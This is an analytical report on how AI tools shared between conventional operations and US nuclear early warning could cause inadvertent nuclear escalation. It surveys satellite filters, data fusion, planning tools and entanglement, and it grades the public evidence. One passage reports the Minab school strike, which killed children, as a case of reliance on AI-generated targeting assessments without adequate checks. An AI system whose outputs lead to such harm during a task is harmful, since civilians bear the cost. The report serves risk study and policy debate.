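# AI systems shared by conventional operations and nuclear warning, and the risk of inadvertent escalation

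## How nuclear warning and conventional operations came to share systems

A nuclear warning system consists of the satellites, radars, communication links, computers and staff that a nuclear-armed state uses to detect a missile attack and alert its leaders. It is part of a larger system, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which also helps leaders decide how to respond and carries their orders to the forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) repeats an estimate that American NC3 consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

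During the Cold War, some of the most important warning and communications equipment had only a nuclear role. Today the infrared satellites that would detect an attack on American cities also help shoot down conventional missiles in regional wars, and the hardened satellites that would carry a launch order also serve conventional forces. Armed forces are now adding artificial intelligence that can serve both purposes. An enemy in a conventional war therefore has conventional reasons to attack these systems, and the owner may be unable to tell whether an attack has a conventional or a nuclear purpose. The owner could mistake the attack, or even a malfunction, for the start of a nuclear war and respond accordingly.

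### From launch to decision

The American warning process is the best documented. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) reproduces the three stages set by US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces. In detection, sensors and operators distinguish an event such as a missile launch from background noise (aurora, solar glare) and known satellites. Discrimination establishes whether the event threatens the United States, its forces or its allies, based on its location and heading. Notification sends the result to command centres by data link or voice. Tuning can change how many false reports each stage produces but cannot eliminate them.

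All of this has to fit into the flight time of an intercontinental missile, about half an hour. Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, reconstructed the sequence for a Russian attack. (Bruce Blair had served as a missile launch officer before becoming a scholar of nuclear command.)

| Minutes after launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust plume and send the data to several command centres |
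| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America |
| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, staff notify the president and bring advisers into a conference call |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight and warning teams confirm the attack |
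| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–22 | The president gives an order and proves their identity; the Pentagon transmits the order; crews authenticate it |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

How long the president has depends on what one counts. Blair's schedule allows about seven minutes after the first briefing. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, gives two to three minutes at best. The president has sole authority over nuclear use, which Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces to a 1948 policy that the Pentagon reaffirmed in 2024.

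The main protection against a false alarm is dual phenomenology, the rule that warning staff look for confirmation of an attack from "two independent information sources using different physical principles", a Pentagon phrase quoted by the Congressional Research Service. In practice, the two sources are infrared satellites and radar. Sunlight glinting off cloud may fool an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of American NC3 for the Federation of American Scientists, links the Pentagon's guidance on dual phenomenology to two false alarms, caused by a training tape in 1979 and a failed computer chip in 1980. Both times, the sensors were working and the fault lay in the computers behind them.

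In Blair's sequence, the radars contribute only after the president is on the phone. For roughly the first ten minutes, satellites provide the only evidence. A state that lost them would have to rely on radar, as the United States did in the 1960s, when its first missile-warning radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. By Blair's figures, about ten minutes pass between the president's order and the launch of the last land-based missile. That would leave about five minutes in total for assessment, briefing and decision.

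The time pressure comes from launch under attack, the option in the war plans to fire land-based missiles after sensors have shown an attack on its way and before the warheads arrive. Silos cannot move, so missiles left in them may be destroyed. Submarines at sea do not face this pressure, and in Blair's timeline they begin to fire five minutes or more after the first Russian warheads have landed. The National Security Archive (2019) assembled documents that include a Strategic Air Command history of 1968, in which firing on warning was the preferred military response to Soviet submarine-launched missiles. Launch under attack then entered the American war plan and official employment policy under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

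The option to launch under attack makes the condition of the warning sensors much more urgent. A government that planned to ride out an attack and retaliate afterwards would take the loss of a satellite seriously, but could investigate it for hours. If the government plans to launch within half an hour, the loss may take away that option. Acton (2019) argues in *For Better or for Worse* that attacks on warning systems would be less dangerous if the United States or Russia relied less on launch under attack. He also judged that China was considering the posture, probably for use in a crisis rather than every day, and was building the technology for it. The United States is also revising its guidance. In August the Arms Control Association (2026) reported that the Pentagon plans to emphasise tactical nuclear weapons and limited options, and possibly to give less weight to certain missions of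 the strategic forces.

### Four ways a war can become nuclear

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and the concern here is the step from conventional to nuclear war. Escalation is deliberate when a government takes that step on purpose, for example because it is losing or wants to frighten its opponent into stopping. It is accidental when a mishap or malfunction causes something nobody chose, such as a weapon going off. It is unauthorised when someone uses a weapon, or orders its use, without the right to do so.

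Inadvertent escalation results from military acts or threats that the side making them did not intend to be escalatory. Each act may still be a deliberate choice by someone with full authority. For example, one side blinds a satellite so that its conventional missiles get through, and the other concludes that a nuclear strike is coming and readies its own weapons, a response the first side did not intend to provoke. In *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017), the Russian contributors, Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov, describe how great powers can be drawn into war through a chain of such moves, with each side regarding its own operations as defensive and the enemy's as aggressive or disproportionate. Their leading example is the Cuban Missile Crisis.

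The line between inadvertent and accidental escalation is blurred. A false alarm begins as a malfunction, but unless machines launch the weapons by themselves, it leads to nuclear use only if people believe it and act on it. During a conventional war, a breakdown in a shared system could look much like an enemy attack on it, at least for the first few minutes, and operators could draw the same wrong conclusion from either.

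Some experts doubt that inadvertent escalation is a serious danger. The Russian contributors report that strategists in their country largely ignore it because they assume that any decision to use nuclear weapons would be a rational political step. Zhao and Li write in the same volume that the idea has no long tradition in China, and that some experts there suspect Americans stress it to hold back Chinese military modernisation. James Acton, the volume's editor and a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, replies that disbelief makes the danger worse, because leaders who think inadvertent escalation is improbable will do less to prevent it in peacetime and will be quicker to interpret an ambiguous event as deliberate in wartime.

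### Entanglement

Analysts call the ties between nuclear and non-nuclear forces entanglement. The Carnegie volume distinguishes three dimensions of it:

- Dual-use delivery systems, meaning missiles or aircraft that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.
- The placing together of nuclear and conventional forces and their support structures, as when both kinds of submarine use the same port.
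- Non-nuclear threats to nuclear weapons and to the command and information systems behind them. A conventional missile that can hit a warning radar is enough.

A year later, Acton, Li and Zhao's *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* listed dual-use command systems as a separate form of entanglement. This form is the most relevant to AI, but for a long time it was not the main focus of discussion.

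Discussion of inadvertent escalation goes back to the 1980s and the prospect of a war between NATO and the Soviet Union. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), Barry Posen made the classic argument that a large conventional campaign could wear down Soviet nuclear forces and their warning network even if NATO did not intend to. For example, a navy hunting attack submarines in northern waters would also threaten the submarines that carried nuclear missiles. Interest faded with the end of the Cold War and returned with the rise of China. In "Would China Go Nuclear?" (2017), Caitlin Talmadge asked whether an American conventional campaign might lead Beijing to fear for its nuclear arsenal. The Atlantic Council (2021) counts both works, along with Acton's later article, among the most important in the field.

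The revived debate was still almost entirely American and focused on a war with China, which the Carnegie volume of 2017 set out to correct. Its Russian and Chinese contributors agreed that the danger was real but differed over its size. The Russians thought that even a local war could grow quickly and unintentionally into a global nuclear one. Zhao and Li held that the risks were growing but were somewhat smaller than many foreigners believed, because of Chinese policy choices. They noted that Chinese experts have great faith in their country's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Many of those experts also think that the likelihood of escalation depends on how a state deploys and uses technology, not on the technology alone. This is a fair objection to any account that explains nuclear escalation by hardware alone, and later American work partly addresses it by treating military doctrine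 as a separate cause.

Earlier writers had mostly asked what American attacks would do to other countries' nuclear forces. In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) also considered what Chinese or Russian attacks would do to the United States, which analysts had hardly examined since the Cold War. He also shifted attention from the weapons to the command systems, many of which are in space or far from any likely battlefield. He used the term "incidental attack" for a non-nuclear attack that is meant to weaken conventional operations but, by hitting a dual-use system, also weakens nuclear command. He described three mechanisms by which such an attack might lead to nuclear use.

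### Why the overlap grew

Acton attributes the growing risk to four developments. The first is better non-nuclear weapons. Acton (2018) notes in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review* that during the Cold War a state generally needed nuclear weapons to destroy its enemy's warning or command systems. Anti-satellite weapons, precise conventional missiles and cyber attacks have removed that need. Long-range hypersonic weapons could also threaten radars, satellite ground stations and even airborne command posts, currently the hardest communication assets to reach.

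New weapons can also give existing warning sensors a new role without any change to the sensors themselves. A boost-glide weapon is lifted to hypersonic speed by a rocket and then glides to its target, largely invisible to ballistic missile warning radars. Warning satellites are probably the best means of detecting its launch. Acton argued in 2019 that if the United States fielded conventional boost-glide weapons, Russian warning satellites, and perhaps Chinese ones, would almost inevitably acquire a conventional role, which would give the United States a reason to attack them.

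The second development is growing reliance on dual-use equipment. Until the mid-1980s, American warning satellites had the sole task of detecting nuclear-armed missiles, according to a passage of Acton's study that appears in The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*. They now also cue defences against conventional missiles. Cost is a large part of the reason, since separate command systems for nuclear and conventional war would be very expensive. A sensor that detects every hot rocket plume on Earth is also useful to a commander under missile fire. Expense and administrative convenience also led the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to put nuclear and conventional forces on the same bases, according to the Russian chapter of the Carnegie volume. Shielding conventional forces was not China's reason for mixing them with nuclear ones either,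 Zhao and Li write, but China has since noticed that the mixture may deter attack and is reluctant to give it up.

Savings after the Cold War also reduced redundancy, Acton's third driver. By his count in early 2018, the United States would soon depend on six satellites to detect a nuclear attack and four to communicate with its nuclear forces, with a handful of radars, transmitters and aircraft as backup. In 2014 General William Shelton, then head of Air Force Space Command, had acknowledged that losing a single warning satellite could end continuous coverage of all potential launch areas. Acton found too little public information to say whether Russian and Chinese systems had also lost redundancy. This driver is also the easiest to reverse. The Congressional Research Service describes American plans for a "proliferated and resilient" set of warning satellites in low and medium orbits, with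 $3.5 billion in the 2026 budget request for space-based warning and tracking and a further $9.4 billion assumed from separate legislation. More satellites would make each loss matter less, but they would still be dual-use.

The last driver is doctrine. All three powers are developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on the systems an enemy uses to see and communicate. Russian strategists believe that NATO's long-range precision weapons depend on satellites, and conclude that Russia would have to attack them. Some Chinese experts recommend destroying American warning satellites so that conventional missiles can reach regional targets. The United States has few troops near the Baltic states and plans to reinforce them rapidly, so Acton reasons that in a war there it would probably strike targets deep inside Russia, including command systems, to gain time. He adds that a larger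 peacetime force would reduce the need for such strikes, though Moscow would find it provocative. Doctrine seems to depend more on choice than the other three drivers do, and a change in war plans could weaken it without any new equipment.

### Which systems do both jobs

The evidence for the United States is mostly official. The US government acknowledges that its early-warning satellites and radars warn of nuclear attack and also trigger defences against conventional missiles. Hayes found that one ground control station processes the infrared data for both purposes, sending strategic warning over one network and warning of regional missile attacks over another. The upgraded radars in Greenland, California and Britain have two primary missions, attack warning and missile defence, and also track objects in space. The Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites, which withstand jamming and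 nuclear effects, provide communications for both nuclear and conventional forces.

Some of these multi-mission radars are more likely targets than others, however. In 2019 Acton thought that only the British one, at Fylingdales, was likely to play a significant part in defence against conventional missiles. The others are in the wrong places for missiles of current range.

Russia publishes much less, but Acton, Li and Zhao state that its system "certainly contains dual-use components". The clearest case is its ground-based radars, which warn of nuclear attack and also track objects in space. This tracking could help Russia attack American satellites, so the United States might strike the radars to protect its satellites. Some Russian communication satellites serve both general military operations and the command of missile submarines and bombers. Russia's warning satellites may have had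 no conventional role as of 2019, and Acton expected them to gain one only as American weapons changed.

Outsiders know more about China's weapons than about its command system. The DF-26, an intermediate-range missile, reportedly comes in one version that accepts either nuclear or conventional warheads, and some missile bases oversee both nuclear and conventional brigades. Acton, Li and Zhao infer from the bases that some command equipment may also be located together. In September 2018 they wrote only that the Chinese command system "may" contain dual-use parts. A month later Acton (2018), in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities*, wrote that China and Russia both "almost certainly" use some, citing Chinese air-defence radars that help protect both nuclear and conventional forces. Protecting both kinds of force is a weaker form of dual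 use than carrying launch orders and conventional traffic over the same link. The claim that Chinese links carry both is still an inference, and the evidence is now eight years old.

### Sharing that does not show in the hardware

Everything on these lists is a physical object. An outsider can photograph a radar, work out which way it faces and make a reasonable guess at its jobs. AI adds a kind of sharing that outsiders cannot detect this way, because two warning channels with separate sensors can still use the same software, data or computers.

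In the United States, conditions are developing that could let one AI model serve both nuclear warning and conventional operations. Hays describes an NC3 system whose parts, many of them analogue, are only now going digital, and whose modernisation must fit in with Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's effort to connect the sensors and forces of all the services. A new ground system for the next infrared satellites is meant to fuse data better, and such ground systems are doing more of the work of integrating many networks. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions and needed "advanced platforms across multiple classifications". These changes remove much of the technical separation that old, incompatible equipment provided, though they do not prove that one model already serves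 both missions.

Conventional operations and nuclear warning could share AI in several ways. Engineers might train a program to recognise missile plumes for regional defence and then adapt it to warn of attack on the homeland, and any blind spots would probably carry over. Two different programs might learn from the same archive of past launches. Or they might share only a data centre, which an enemy could attack to disrupt conventional operations without knowing that nuclear warning ran there too. The owner might not know either, unless someone had kept a record of which systems depend on which. A software update can give a program a new mission in an afternoon, whereas giving a satellite one takes years.

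Dual phenomenology requires sensors that work on different physical principles, as infrared and radar do, but it offers less protection if one model interprets the data from both. A single error in that model can produce two reports that agree but are wrong, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The reports would formally satisfy the rule without providing the independent confirmation it is meant to ensure. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 also arose in shared computers, and staff could expose them by checking the separate sensors. That check works only as long as people can still see what each sensor reported before the software combined the data.

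American policy on AI in nuclear command mostly addresses the danger of a machine deciding to launch. The government has promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress added that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, naming the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities and the requirement for positive human action in executing an order. A warning model shared with conventional forces could give the humans in the loop inaccurate information without compromising any of these three safeguards.

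## Where AI does both jobs today

Public sources show the United States adding AI to ground stations, networks and headquarters that already serve both conventional operations and nuclear warning. No public source identifies an AI model that armed forces now use for both.

The table grades the American evidence. "Documented" means officials or other informed people describe something that exists. "Planned" means there is a budget request, a call for bids or a stated aim. "Inferred" means nobody has reported it, but known arrangements make it plausible. Most rows need more than one grade, because a system may be known to serve both missions but not known to contain AI.

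| Where AI comes in | What goes in, and what comes out | Conventional users | Strategic-warning users | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite data | Tracks of hot objects; the same tracks labelled real or false | Regional commanders, missile-defence crews | Crews who warn national leaders | Sharing documented; AI filter documented in development, unconfirmed in service |
| Radar data | Radar echoes; tracks and identities of objects | Missile-defence crews, satellite trackers | Crews who confirm an attack | Sharing documented; AI inferred |
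| Fusion of many sources | Satellite, radar, video and intelligence data; one picture with scored alerts | Air, space and missile defence, border surveillance | Staff who assess an attack on North America | AI planned; strategic use inferred |
| Decision support and planning | Intelligence, maps and plans; target options, draft plans, summaries | Planners and targeting staff | Commanders who judge a warning in context | Conventional use documented; strategic use inferred |
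| Cyber defence | Network traffic and logs; alerts about intruders | Defenders of military networks | Defenders of NC3 | AI for NC3 documented; a common tool inferred |
| Models, cloud computing, data centres | Data and computing jobs; trained models and results | All of the above | Possibly all of the above | Shared networks documented; AI data centres planned; shared models inferred |

### Satellite and radar data

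Infrared warning satellites detect many hot objects that are not missiles. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reported more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. A team at Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the US Space Force, won an internal competition with a plan to remove most of the false alarms using machine learning. The program measures dozens of features, such as speed and altitude, of each track (the path of a hot object across successive images), then labels the track real or false. In a study of more than 100,000 tracks, it removed 80 per cent of the false ones and discarded no real event. At the reported volume, operators would examine roughly 45 events a day instead of more than 200.

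For nuclear warning, the more important result is that the filter discarded no real events. Sodders does not give the number of real events in the sample. If the sample had the usual mix, it contained only about 80, and a filter that discards one real launch in a hundred would still keep all of them more than 40% of the time. None of those launches was a nuclear attack, so the study could not show how the filter would treat one.

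The defence company Northrop Grumman developed the filtering software. Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that it would be installed in the ground stations of the Space-Based Infrared System, the main set of American warning satellites, and begin operating in 2025. C4ISRNET noted in January 2024 that other infrared satellites might use it too. The Space Force expected to accept the software formally by early 2025, but nobody appears to have announced that it did. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an overview published in November, still describes it only as a project under development in 2024, so it may be in use, delayed or cancelled.

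If an AI filter is in use in the shared ground station, it very probably handles both strategic and theatre warning. Space Operations Command, which runs the Space Force's warning satellites, described its Mission Delta 4 as providing both kinds of warning and cueing missile-defence forces. If the filter wrongly discarded a launch, a regional commander and the president's warning staff would both miss it, at least until radars picked up the missile.

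The Space Force is also replacing the ground software. In September 2025 one of the delta's squadrons accepted new data-processing software from the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE) programme, which will support both the current satellites and the next generation. Space Operations Command promised more speed and accuracy but did not mention AI. FORGE is modular, so engineers can replace one part without rebuilding the rest. Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025) quoted an officer on how easily the Space Force could add capabilities or sensors, and reported that the command-and-control part should be fully operational in 2028. The Space Force could therefore add an AI filter to strategic warning through an ordinary update, though no official has described such a plan.

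Any model trained on the operators' records would learn mostly from conventional war. Whiting (2026) told the Senate in *Fiscal Year 2027 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command* that the command's sensors had tracked more than 6,000 missile launches in 2025, or about 500 a month. Sodders's ratio implies five or six real events a month, so the two counts almost certainly use different definitions. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel in the twelve-day war of June 2025, while no country tests intercontinental missiles in numbers close to these.

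The evidence for AI in radar processing is weaker. Combat Forces Command, formerly Space Operations Command, has accepted a large new radar in Alaska for missile warning and tracking, and plans to use it to track objects in space too. The radar also picks out the dangerous objects in a cluster for the interceptors that defend the United States. It is a good example of shared hardware, but the command credits its performance to "proven ballistic missile defense algorithms", which need not involve machine learning. Agahi calls today's early-warning systems semi-automated and notes that people still interpret their output.

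### Fusing many sources

NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain complex in Colorado combines satellite and radar reports. NORAD, the North American Aerospace Defense Command, is the joint US and Canadian headquarters that warns of attack on the continent. According to HigherGov's *NCMC*, a summary of the system's budget papers, computers correlate missile-launch and air-surveillance data from certified sources. The resulting warnings cover North America and allied regions overseas, and go to the US president, Canada's leaders, the defence secretary and the heads of the major military commands. HigherGov also lists support for nuclear command and control among the system's functions. The system serves both conventional operations and nuclear warning, but there is no public sign that it uses AI.

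The word "certified" may explain part of that, since new software would presumably have to pass a formal process before its output could count as warning. But an AI tool could reach the same officers sooner on a separate screen that nobody classes as part of the warning system.

The Air Force's budget request for 2027 includes a new $39.2 million item for experiments at NORAD and at US Northern Command, the headquarters for homeland defence, according to Forecast International's *NORAD's Two Paths Amid Modernization* (2026). Part of the money would modernise data centres so that staff can use AI to draft operation plans, summarise intelligence and combine data. The Air Force also promises analysts "AI driven dashboards and alerts" that fuse sensor feeds with logistics and mission plans. Its examples are all conventional tasks, namely border monitoring, tracking illicit trafficking and general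 awareness of what is moving near the continent. But the general who leads both commands is also responsible for attack assessment, which *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot* (2026) lists alongside defending airspace and warning of threats at sea.

Defense Daily's *AI/ML to Help Provide Advanced Warning to Decision Makers, VanHerck Says* reports that Guillot's predecessor was already promoting AI in 2021 as a way to give leaders more options based on data from many sensors. The 2027 request still pays for experiments, which suggests slow progress, at least in the unclassified part of the budget.

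A more ambitious project is at an earlier stage. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited companies to propose AI software for identifying space and missile threats. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* sets out the requirements in some detail:

- The software must take in live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor feeds, geographic data and classified intelligence reports.
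- It must tell closely spaced objects apart, even when the data are poor, and attribute events to particular actors or weapons.
- Each result must come with a confidence score, the reasoning behind it and a record of where the data came from.
- Results must appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two.
- Output must go both to human operators and directly to other machines, in workflows that range from an analyst's approval to full automation.

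DIU does not mention nuclear warning. In *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, Peck (2026) connects the project with conventional missile defence, where crews short of expensive interceptors must decide within moments which missiles to engage. Agahi cites the same project as an example of AI that might help with nuclear early warning. Her reading is plausible because many of the inputs would be the same, and DIU's terms allow several organisations in the department to buy the product. But bids closed only on 24 September, so the software may not exist yet, and its use in nuclear warning remains an inference.

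Space Command is the other headquarters that uses fusion software and has warning duties. It is responsible for delivering missile warning to national leaders and to forces in the field. Whiting, who leads it, reported that the command had strengthened its data fusion and AI in the past year and would continue to experiment with the Maven Smart System. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines data and command functions in one interface, and NATO uses a version of it. Whiting did not tell the senators whether Maven receives any warning data.

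### Missile defence

Missile defence gives engineers the best reason to combine the two missions, because interceptors need the same early data as warning officers, but faster. Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would link sensors and interceptors on land, at sea and in space. In a panel discussion published by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, Guillot said that the sensing network, data fusion and command links needed to defend the homeland would also help American forces in other regions. This amounts to a plan for dual-use infrastructure, although Guillot did not call it that or mention AI.

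Companies are supplying the AI separately. Peck reports that in July 2026 Northrop Grumman announced a partnership with the AI firm Camgian to build AI into air and missile defence, and that the arms maker BAE has teamed up with Scale AI. These are announcements of intent, and they do not establish that any AI tool is part of Golden Dome, much less of nuclear warning.

New weapons are also making the two missions harder to separate. Guillot told senators that China has begun to field a conventionally armed intercontinental missile that can reach Alaska, and that Russian doctrine provides for conventional cruise-missile strikes on North American infrastructure. An alert of missiles heading for the United States would then no longer necessarily mean a nuclear attack. The strategic warning system would also have to warn of conventional attacks, even if it shared nothing with forces overseas.

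### Joint all-domain command and control

The Pentagon's strategy for joint all-domain command and control contains the most explicit official aim of connecting nuclear and conventional command. The fourth of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) outlines the strategy's three functions, called "sense", "make sense" and "act". Sensors gather data, which software and staff turn into an understanding of the situation, and commanders use that understanding to direct forces. AI would mainly serve the second function, sorting and analysing incoming information with growing speed and autonomy.

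At a minimum, integration would mean that the nuclear and conventional networks exchange messages in a common format, which would create few new dependencies. A deeper version would have both use the same data and the same software to interpret it, so a single AI error could affect both. The stated aim is compatible with either. It is also unclear how far the work has gone. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 report in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide its spending on the effort and measure progress. If the Pentagon lacked a way to measure progress, outsiders can hardly estimate it. The link to nuclear command is therefore treated here as planned.

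### Decision support and planning

AI is most firmly established in conventional planning and intelligence. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that integrating AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now. The department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The most notable recent military use was in the war against Iran, where AI supported intelligence analysis and planning.

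Agahi similarly reports that American forces used AI in that war to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which greatly shortened the targeting process. She cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, as a case of reliance on AI-generated assessments without adequate checks on the underlying intelligence. According to Whiting, the same campaign also relied on space-based missile warning. The warning satellites are also used to watch for nuclear attack, but nobody has reported that AI processed their warnings.

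More planning tools are coming. Defense Daily's *DoD Wants Generative AI Solutions To Aid Joint Planning* reported on Thunderforge, a DIU project that would use generative AI to help staff write joint operational plans faster. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, described a tool that goes further by having software agents propose targets, and noted persistent concerns about how to govern these agents.

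Scharre and Depp's judgement is the best evidence that AI has not already taken over nuclear warning. But it is mainly about where the Pentagon directs its effort, and conventional operations and nuclear warning can share an AI system without a nuclear AI programme. A regional commander's staff might adopt an AI tool to summarise enemy movements for a conventional campaign. If a warning centre reports a possible launch during that campaign, the officers advising the president will want to know what the enemy has been doing, and the tool's summary may be the quickest answer available. The tool would then be part of strategic warning, though nobody had bought it for that purpose.

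The Nuclear Threat Initiative takes this broader view in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026). In it, Isabelle Williams argues that AI used for intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support could influence how leaders interpret warnings and judge an adversary's intentions. She calls such a role in nuclear operations "an emerging reality" but does not identify a particular system, and her examples of AI in use come from the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran. Her claim covers everything that feeds a nuclear decision, so it is compatible with Scharre and Depp's claim about what the Pentagon is setting out to automate. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, gave some support to both claims when he listed AI among the many things the Pentagon is integrating as it rebuilds its nuclear forces and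 NC3, according to Salem's *STRATCOM*.

### Cyber defence

Scharre and Depp name the cyber defence of NC3 as one area where AI is making progress in nuclear command despite the low priority, but they give no product or date. Such tools generally build a picture of normal activity from network traffic and computer logs, then flag departures from it. Some only alert a human analyst, while others can cut a suspicious connection themselves.

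Conventional forces need the same protection against the same intruders, so a common tool would make economic sense. FORGE is an example of how one set of defences can cover both missions. Its latest software included new cyber defences, and an official quoted by Space Systems Command called the programme a model for building such protection into every space system. Neither command attributes the defences to AI. If AI is added to them, it will protect theatre and strategic warning at the same time.

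A cyber-defence tool can affect whether operators trust a sensor or receive its data at all. It attracts less attention than AI that interprets sensor data, perhaps because it does not judge whether a missile is real. Agahi describes a related proposal to have AI look for unusual patterns in sensor readings, so that operators can tell a faulty instrument from an attack. She presents it as a possibility, with no sign that a warning centre has adopted it.

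### Models, cloud computing and data centres

All the systems above run on networks, computers and, increasingly, general-purpose models. The evidence that conventional operations and nuclear warning share these is good for networks, weaker for computers and weakest for models. Whiting told the Senate that missile warning, missile defence and secure communications all depend on the satellite communications now being modernised. The new design relies on virtualisation, which lets operators run several functions on the same physical equipment and move them around.

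The data centre upgrades that NORAD requested would serve a headquarters with both missions, but the budget papers do not specify whether attack assessment would run on the same machines as the new dashboards. DIU wants its threat software to be "cloud-native" and to work with existing government data pipelines. It also wants the software to record how staff use its results and feed those records into training. An operator's habits in a regional war could therefore shape a model that someone later uses for another purpose.

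There is only indirect evidence that conventional operations and nuclear warning share the underlying AI models. Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors have formed partnerships with leading AI companies, and they think these companies' most advanced models will probably augment existing military tools. Only a few companies make such models, so two contractors could build separate tools for separate commands on the same model, with the same weaknesses. To rule this out, the Pentagon would need a list of which model and version each tool uses. Williams gives some reason to doubt that such a list exists, since she finds that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

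### China and Russia

Almost everything known about AI in warning systems concerns the United States. Whiting describes a Chinese fleet of over 1,300 satellites, including more than 500 surveillance satellites that help China's forces find and strike American forces, but identifies no AI that processes their data and does not connect them with nuclear warning. When asked how far other nuclear powers had progressed, Scharre and Depp first cited China's public agreement in 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. That policy concerns the decision to use the weapons and does not specify how much AI China uses to detect an attack. Whiting and Guillot discuss Russia's missiles, jamming and anti-satellite weapons in some detail but do not mention Russian use of AI in early warning.

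Russia certainly has dual-use warning equipment and China almost certainly has dual-use command equipment, so either could share AI between missions in the same ways as the United States. This is an inference from their hardware, as no such programme is known in either country. The lack of evidence does not indicate restraint, because American officials testify in public, publish budget requests and advertise for bids, while Russia and China disclose nothing comparable.

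Secrecy also skews the public information on American systems. DIU has to describe a tool openly to attract commercial bidders, but nobody has to announce when the tool enters classified use. Public sources will therefore tend to contain more plans than working systems, and some of the cases graded here as planned or inferred may already be in service. The grades could also overstate American use, because companies advertise projects that later fail and seldom publicise the failure. The false-track filter could already be in service, or it could have failed.

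## One system with two standards for false alarms

A commander whose base is under missile fire may have only a few minutes to get people into shelters, and a false alarm leads to little more than some lost sleep and work. A president would have somewhat longer to respond to intercontinental missiles, but believing a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Regional forces therefore want fast warnings, even if some are wrong, while national leaders need warnings they can trust. In the United States, both kinds of warning come from the same infrared satellites and control station.

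### "Assured" and "unambiguous" warning

US Strategic Command set out the two standards in SI 534-16, its September 2011 instruction on missile warning. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 through a freedom of information request. Hayes, the institute's director, says a newer instruction may have replaced it and much of the equipment may have changed, but he thinks the basic design still applies.

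For strategic warning, the instruction leaves "little room for error" and calls for timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous information. Theatre warning follows a doctrine called "assured" warning, which is less certain than strategic warning despite its name. Because short-range missiles arrive so soon, theatre commanders chose the fastest possible reports over unambiguous ones, "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports".

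The rules for theatre crews reflect this choice. Failing to report a real launch is a "mission failure", while a crew that reports a launch that never happened must send a cancellation and explain the mistake on a conference call. A sensible crew will therefore report when in doubt, which is the right habit if the only consequence of a false alarm is that people take shelter.

The Theater Event System, which distributes regional warnings, is formally separate from the strategic system but shares components with it. The theatre mission grew out of the nuclear one. Air & Space Forces Magazine traces the expansion to the 1991 Gulf War, when satellites built to watch for a Soviet attack picked up Iraqi Scud missiles. In 2011, regional forces also had their own mobile ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan, which took data directly from older satellites and could feed warnings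 into tactical radio networks. But Hayes points out that a fault in a shared satellite or at the main control station could still affect both missions.

Space Operations Command's newer *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022) blurs the distinction by applying the same adjectives, including "unambiguous", to both theatre and strategic warning. The Space Force may have raised the standard for theatre warning, or the document may just repeat a stock phrase. The directive is more specific about the satellites, stating that their data "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning". The strict standard therefore applies to satellites and radars together, and the satellites can be fairly permissive as long as the radars check them.

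### Button presses and mistyped missiles

Theatre crews also work with fewer safeguards in wartime. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to send a missile warning, such as pressing the release button twice. The same operator takes both actions, so this is not the two-person rule. In a crisis or war, the site commander may allow a single action. The rule and its exception go back at least to U.S. Strategic Command's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004).

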